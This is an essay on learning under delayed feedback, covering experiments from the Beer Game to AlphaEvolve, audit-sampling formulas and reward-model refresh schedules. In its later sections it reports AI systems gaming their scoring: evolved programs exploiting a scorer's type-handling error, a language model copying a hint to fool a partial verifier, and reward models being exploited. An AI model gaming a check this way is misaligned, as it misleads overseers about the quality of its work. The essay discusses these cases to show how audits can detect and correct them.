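Even managers who want a good long-term result can make poor decisions while they wait for it. Sterman (1987) studied this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* using the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from stock and order more beer, which takes several weeks to arrive. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week and every unfilled order costs a dollar. Players record their own stock and orders but may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers want.

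Customer demand changed only once, from four to eight cases a week, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and stocks swung between shortage and glut in cycles of about 21 weeks. In the 11 games with reliable records, which involved 44 players, teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

Sterman fitted a similar rule to each player's decisions and found that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first hasn't arrived. The best version of the rule counted everything on order, so a player following it could correct the whole shortfall at once without overshooting. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

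All the games had the same built-in delays, so they show that people handle delay badly but not how much worse they do as delays grow. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) tested the effect of longer delays in two experiments with a simulated service firm. When several strategies could work, longer delays led both experienced managers and other participants towards those with quick returns, even if other strategies would have produced better results in the end. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports that noise hurt learning only when delays were short, because long delays had already impaired it severely.

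In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman describe how managers can learn the wrong lesson. When output is too low, a manager presses workers to produce more, and they skip maintenance to do so. Output rises at once, but machines break down later. The manager concludes that the pressure worked and may blame the later fall in output on lazy workers, which seems to justify more pressure.

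The same researchers simulated this problem on a computer in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009). They used four learning rules, from simple trial and error to more sophisticated methods, to divide resources among activities. All four reliably found the best division when the assumed delays were correct. When the assumed delays were wrong, learning slowed greatly, and in many cases the division kept changing or settled at a worse one. The cause is faulty credit assignment. If maintenance takes ten weeks to affect output and the manager expects four, the manager matches each result with the wrong week's decision. The simulations had no human participants, but they show that a more sophisticated learning rule doesn't solve the problem by itself.

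### Does experience help?

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), 122 students, most of them studying management, ran a new product for ten simulated years. They set prices and production capacity every quarter, and new capacity took an average of about a year to arrive. After each decision they saw complete and accurate results. They could play five rounds without time pressure.

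Average profit rose from 13% of a simple rule's profit in the first round to 63% in the fifth. But participants still did much worse when strong word of mouth or a long-lasting product made sales boom and then collapse, and experience didn't reduce that gap. They relied more on the levels of demand they remembered from earlier rounds and less on current demand. They had apparently learned roughly how large the market would become, but not how their own decisions contributed to the boom. The study varied the strength of these effects but not the length of the delay.

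Experience can also make people too sure of themselves. In Rahmandad and Gary's experiments, managers did worse than other participants when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected, because they trusted their earlier beliefs more.

### Decisions that suit quick measures

Netflix could act on a two-week forecast more safely than doctors could act on a heart monitor, partly because it can withdraw a bad change. If it launched a version on day 14 and reviewed it on day 63, a mistake would last seven weeks. Netflix also makes many such decisions. A firm that launches one version based on the index has a 21% chance of choosing one without a significant 63-day improvement, but if it launches 50, it can expect about 40 to have one. Making many decisions helps less if the same bias affects them all, for example if the index always favours sensational titles that users soon tire of.

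A later check can find such a bias only if the organisation collects the right results. Reviewing launched versions after 63 days would reveal the unsuccessful ones, but not the improvements that the index rejected. To find those, Netflix would have to run a random sample of rejected versions for the full 63 days. The check must also come while the firm can still act on the results, and bankruptcy comes too late for that.

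Managers also need to match late results with the decisions that caused them. A plant manager who cuts maintenance could write down when breakdowns are likely to start rising, then compare output before and after that date.

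## How can a fast signal and a slow one be combined?

Netflix can use its two-week forecast to decide which versions to launch, and the 63-day results to decide which of them to keep. This uses the slow signal only at the end. Designers can also use it to choose which fast signal a learner uses, evaluate the few candidates that pass fast tests, correct the average of many fast judgments, or adjust a quick response while it is still under way.

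### Letting the slow signal choose the fast one

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen argues that evolution, markets and some kinds of machine learning all nest a fast learning loop inside a slow one. The outer loop learns very slowly, but from results that nobody can fake forever, such as death or bankruptcy. The inner loop learns quickly from other signals and may optimize for the wrong goal, in which case the outer loop eventually replaces it.

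In evolution, the outer signal is reproductive success, and the inner loop is a brain that learns from pleasure, pain and appetite. In a market, the outer signal is profit, while managers inside each firm plan by command and judge the results by their own measures. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because arranging every task through a market would cost too much. Branwen adds that planning can be faster and more efficient than competition but may go badly wrong, and that bankruptcy limits the damage.

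In machine learning, meta-learning, or learning to learn, combines a slow learning process with a fast one. Suppose food is in the left or right arm of a maze and occasionally switches sides. A program that learns one fixed rule, such as always turning left, finds food about half the time. A network with a memory, trained on long sequences of trials, can learn to change sides after a few failures. This training, called the outer loop, takes a great many trials to find the rule, but the network then adapts to each switch within a few.

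The outer loop can improve the inner one only if successful versions reproduce. Branwen argues that firms vary and face selection but hardly reproduce. A bacterium's offspring is nearly identical to it, whereas a new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent company succeed. If surviving firms are 20% more efficient than average and new firms inherit a tenth of that advantage, the breeder's equation gives a 2% rise in efficiency per generation, or about 0.07% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. A developer can copy a program exactly, so the same selection would add 20% per generation, and a generation might last an hour. Firms can also imitate rivals or hire their staff, but that is learning inside the inner loop. Bankruptcy mostly removes the worst firms and does little to improve the rest.

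*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used nested loops to train agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent takes thousands of actions in a match but gets only one result.

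The game also gives points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base. Each of 30 agents had its own weights for 13 kinds of event and used reinforcement learning to maximize its weighted points. An outer loop replaced agents that won less often with copies of agents that won more. The copies inherited the event weights, with small changes, along with settings such as the learning rate. The slow signal required no extra play because every training match already had a result. The researchers also tended to match agents of similar skill, which kept the results uncertain and therefore informative.

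The best weights changed during training, so a designer who fixed them in advance would have had to choose between doing well early and doing well later. At first, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled.

Agents trained only on whether they won learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned weights improved but levelled off below strong human players, and agents with evolved weights overtook those players. On new maps, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. Two professional game testers practised for 12 hours against one fixed pair of agents and still won only a quarter of the games. The agents' quick reactions and accurate aim partly explain these results, but the agents still won more often than people after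 the researchers reduced their aim to human accuracy.

Training on wins alone failed, which shows how little a learner may get from a slow signal by itself. The comparison with hand-tuned weights doesn't isolate the benefit of evolving the weights, because the full method also used a varied population of opponents and a network that worked at two timescales. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the outer loop is greedy. It copies whichever agents win now, so it can lose a set of weights that would have won later, and the agents may become too alike.

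### Cheap tests first

A slow test is practical if only a few candidates take it. Successive halving is a simple way to arrange this. It divides the budget equally among several rounds, splits each round's budget among the remaining candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. With 64 recipes and 384 tasters, for example, the baker can run six rounds of 64 tasters each.

| Round | Recipes | New tasters for each | Total for each so far |
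|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 |

If the baker divided the tasters equally, every recipe would get six. With the same total number of tasters, successive halving gives the two finalists 63 each, but this helps only if the early rounds rarely drop the best recipe.

On a bell curve, the best of 64 candidates is typically about 2.35 standard deviations above average. The table shows how often a first test would eliminate a candidate that good.

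| Correlation between first test and true quality | Keep half | Keep a quarter | Keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 12% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 9% | 31% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

If the recipes' true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the baker's scores from one taster per recipe have a correlation of 0.45 with the true scores. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the recipes then discards the best one about one time in eight, and keeping only the top tenth discards it more than half the time.

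Early tests should therefore be lenient. If a poor candidate passes, a later test can still reject it with one more evaluation, but a good candidate that fails won't be tested again.

Taking more readings reduces the losses from noise, but not those from a bias against runs that start slowly. Developers often compare training runs after a short time and continue only the best. That would have been a mistake with Patel and colleagues' Bossfight agents, because those with one life started slowly but finished ahead. A developer can guard against this mistake by letting a few randomly chosen rejected runs continue to the end. The final results of those runs also show how often the early test is wrong.

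*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent from Google DeepMind that uses staged tests. Language models propose changes to a program, a scoring function evaluates each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. The user can supply tests of increasing difficulty, and a program advances to the next stage only if it has done well enough in all the earlier ones. The proposals come from a fast model that supplies many ideas and a slower, stronger one that occasionally supplies better ones.

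Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible for the full tests to use about 100 hours of computing per program, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions and needed tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. Testing 1,000 programs for 100 hours each would take 100,000 hours, but a one-hour test that first eliminated 90% of them would reduce the total to 11,000. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The whole system produced this result, so it doesn't show how much the staged tests contributed.

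Other developers have since built similar systems, including the open-source OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data. The system compiles and scores each program and keeps only the correct ones that rank near the top.

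Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends evaluating each program in three gates. The first checks the program's syntax and security without running its main code, and a program that fails gets an enormous penalty and no further tests. The second checks whether the program works, and the third measures its performance, such as its speed. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises counting how many tests a program passes at the second gate instead of giving a single pass or fail. A program that passes four of five tests ranks above one that passes none, so the search can build on the better program.

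Fast early tests don't stop a program that exploits an error in the final test, and a more efficient search finds such an error sooner. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that some programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value that the scoring function handled incorrectly.

### Auditing a random sample

Staged tests send the most promising candidates to the slow signal, whereas an audit sends a random sample.

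Suppose a company wants to know the average quality of its chatbot's answers. A quick judge scores N answers, and experts score a random n of them. The company uses the audited answers to fit a line that predicts the experts' score from the judge's. It then applies the line to all N answers and averages the predictions. The variance of this estimate is about

σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N,

where σ² is the variance of the experts' scores and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The judge's scores account for a share ρ² of the variation in the experts' scores, and the company can average that part over all N answers. It sees the rest only in the n audited answers. A judge that is always ten points too generous does no harm here, because the audits reveal the difference.

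If the judge costs c_f per answer and an expert costs c_s, the company gets the most precision for its money by auditing a share

n/N = √[(1 − ρ²)/ρ² × c_f/c_s].

With a correlation of 0.8 and costs of 1 cent per judge score and $1 per expert audit, the best share of answers to audit is 7.5%. For $850, the company can have the judge score 10,000 answers and the experts audit 750 of them. If the experts mark each answer good or bad and about half are good, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. Spending the whole $850 on experts would give a standard error of 1.7 points.

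For a comparison at equal cost, the last column of the next table shows how many expert verdicts would give the same precision as $100 split in the best way between the two signals.

| Correlation | Best share to audit | Expert verdicts matched by $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 103 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 119 |
| 0.8 | 7.5% | 216 |
| 0.95 | 3.3% | 603 |

Expert verdicts cost $1 each. Even at one cent per verdict, a judge with a correlation of 0.3 is barely worth using, and below about 0.2 the company should use only experts.

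These figures apply to an average. Even 750 random audits have a 47% chance of missing an exploit that appears in one answer in 1,000.

Audits can also correct a verifier during training. To correct for wrongly rejected answers, Cai and colleagues recheck a random sample of the rejected answers and estimate the total number of mistakes by dividing the number found by the share rechecked. Suppose a rule-based verifier accepts 800 answers and rejects 1,000, and a small language model rechecks 100 of the rejected ones and finds that 20 are right. That implies about 200 wrongly rejected answers. If the 800 accepted answers are all right, the verifier rejects about 200 of the 1,000 right answers, or 20%. Cai and colleagues keep a moving average of this estimate so that it stays current as the answers of the model being trained change.

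Moya and colleagues use audits to find the opposite error, wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and push the model away from them. By itself, this push can also make right answers rarer, because the same parameters affect both. They therefore remove the part of the push that would change how quickly the acceptance rate rises. Suppose a model has two parameters and only the first affects the acceptance rate. If the audits suggest changing them by −3 and −4, the method applies only the change to the second. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the push doesn't affect the acceptance rate, any reduction it makes in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in accepted right answers.

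They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right but the beginning wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were right and 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, so it already knew how to copy the hint. They then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO.

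| Share of accepted answers audited | Right answers on new prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% |
| All | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers although hardly any were right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, probably because the model had only one trick to unlearn, so the audited cases resembled the rest. A model with hundreds of unrelated tricks might need many more audits, and the formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces. The comparison shows that a partial sample of slow verdicts can correct a misleading fast signal. It doesn't show that this is the most efficient method, because all the runs had the same number of rounds but the resources used for audits weren't counted.

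### A quick response with a slow correction

An animal reaching for moving prey can't wait for an audit and has to use fast and slow signals together. Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, modelled an arm that follows a moving object. Some nerve cells carry a few bits quickly and others carry many bits slowly, while cells that do both are rare and expensive. In the model, a signal that takes T steps to arrive can distinguish 2^(λT) positions, where λ is the amount of nerve tissue the animal can afford. If the object moves at most ε per step within a range of width β, the largest tracking error is

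εT + β/2^(λT).

The first term is the distance the object moves while the signal is in transit, and the second is the error from the signal's coarseness. With ε = 1, β = 100 and λ = 1, a delay of two steps gives an error of 27, twelve steps give 12, and six steps give 7.6, the lowest error possible with a single path.

A second path helps because the background changes much more slowly than the object moves. The slow path follows the background and tells the fast path where to look, so the fast path has to cover only a narrow range, β_f. If E_s is the slow path's error and T_f the fast path's delay, the total is

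εT_f + (β_f + E_s)/2^(λT_f).

If the background shifts by at most 0.01 per step, a slow path with a delay of twelve steps has an error of only 0.14. If the fast path has a delay of one step and covers a range of 2, the total error is 1 + 2.14/2, or about 2.1. The second path needs its own nerve tissue, but doubling the tissue in a single path would reduce its error only to 4.4.

With the settings Li and colleagues chose, the second path reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten. The improvement disappeared when both paths had the same range, detail and delay. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not animal experiments. The researchers suggest that the model may explain why brains contain a few giant, fast neurons and many connections from motor areas back to sensory ones.

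Those backward connections also help with the shower problem. In the model, a controller that gets its readings one step late and has no record of its own actions should correct only a quarter of the error it senses, to avoid overshooting. A controller that has this record can subtract the corrections already on their way and remove the whole error in one adjustment.

### Teaching a quick judge to copy a slow one

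A fast judge can also learn from a slow one's judgments, as when developers train a reward model on people's choices. Suppose an expert takes 30 minutes to score an answer and a training run needs a million scores. Experts would need 500,000 hours to provide them all. If 10,000 expert judgments are enough to train a reward model, the experts need 5,000 hours and the reward model provides the remaining scores.

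A model trained to copy an expert's judgments is most reliable on answers like those the expert judged. Training the agent changes its answers, so the developer needs new expert verdicts from time to time.

A simple calculation shows what determines how often a developer should refresh the reward model. Suppose new verdicts and retraining cost C, and the loss in each round of training grows by g for every round since the last refresh. If the developer refreshes every m rounds, the average cost per round is about C/m + gm/2, which is lowest when

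m = √(2C/g).

With C = 200 and g = 1, the developer should refresh every 20 rounds. If refreshing costs four times as much, the best interval only doubles.

In practice, the loss doesn't grow so steadily. Training on medical questions went wrong with a weak judge long before it showed any problem with a strong one, so no single schedule would have suited both. A sudden exploit can also ruin a reward model that was accurate a few updates earlier. It is therefore safer to audit a few answers in every round and refresh the judge when agreement falls. Even that may not be enough, because a new search can find ways to fool a retrained judge.

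### Retraining from live use

A company with many users gets new feedback all the time, so it could retrain its model several times a day. Suppose a coding assistant makes a million suggestions every six hours, and the company retrains it on which ones programmers keep. Noise hardly matters with so much data, because the standard error of the share kept is at most 0.05 percentage points. The feedback is also up to date, since each batch comes from the version the company is about to update.

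Bias remains a problem because programmers may keep code that looks right but contains a fault that appears a month later, by which time the company has retrained the assistant about 120 times. The choice of reward also affects which suggestions the assistant makes. If the company rewards the share of suggestions that programmers keep, the assistant can score best by making only the safest ones. If instead a kept suggestion earns 1, a rejected one loses 1 and making no suggestion earns 0, the assistant gains on average from any suggestion with more than a 50% chance of being kept.

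Such a company could run cheap tests before every release and store old versions, so it can return to one if later fault reports suggest it was better. It could also have experts review 200 random suggestions a day. One day's reviews have a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so they can reveal a collapse in quality but not a gradual decline. A month's reviews reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points, but they cover about 120 versions of the assistant, so the experts may see that quality has fallen without knowing which update caused the decline.
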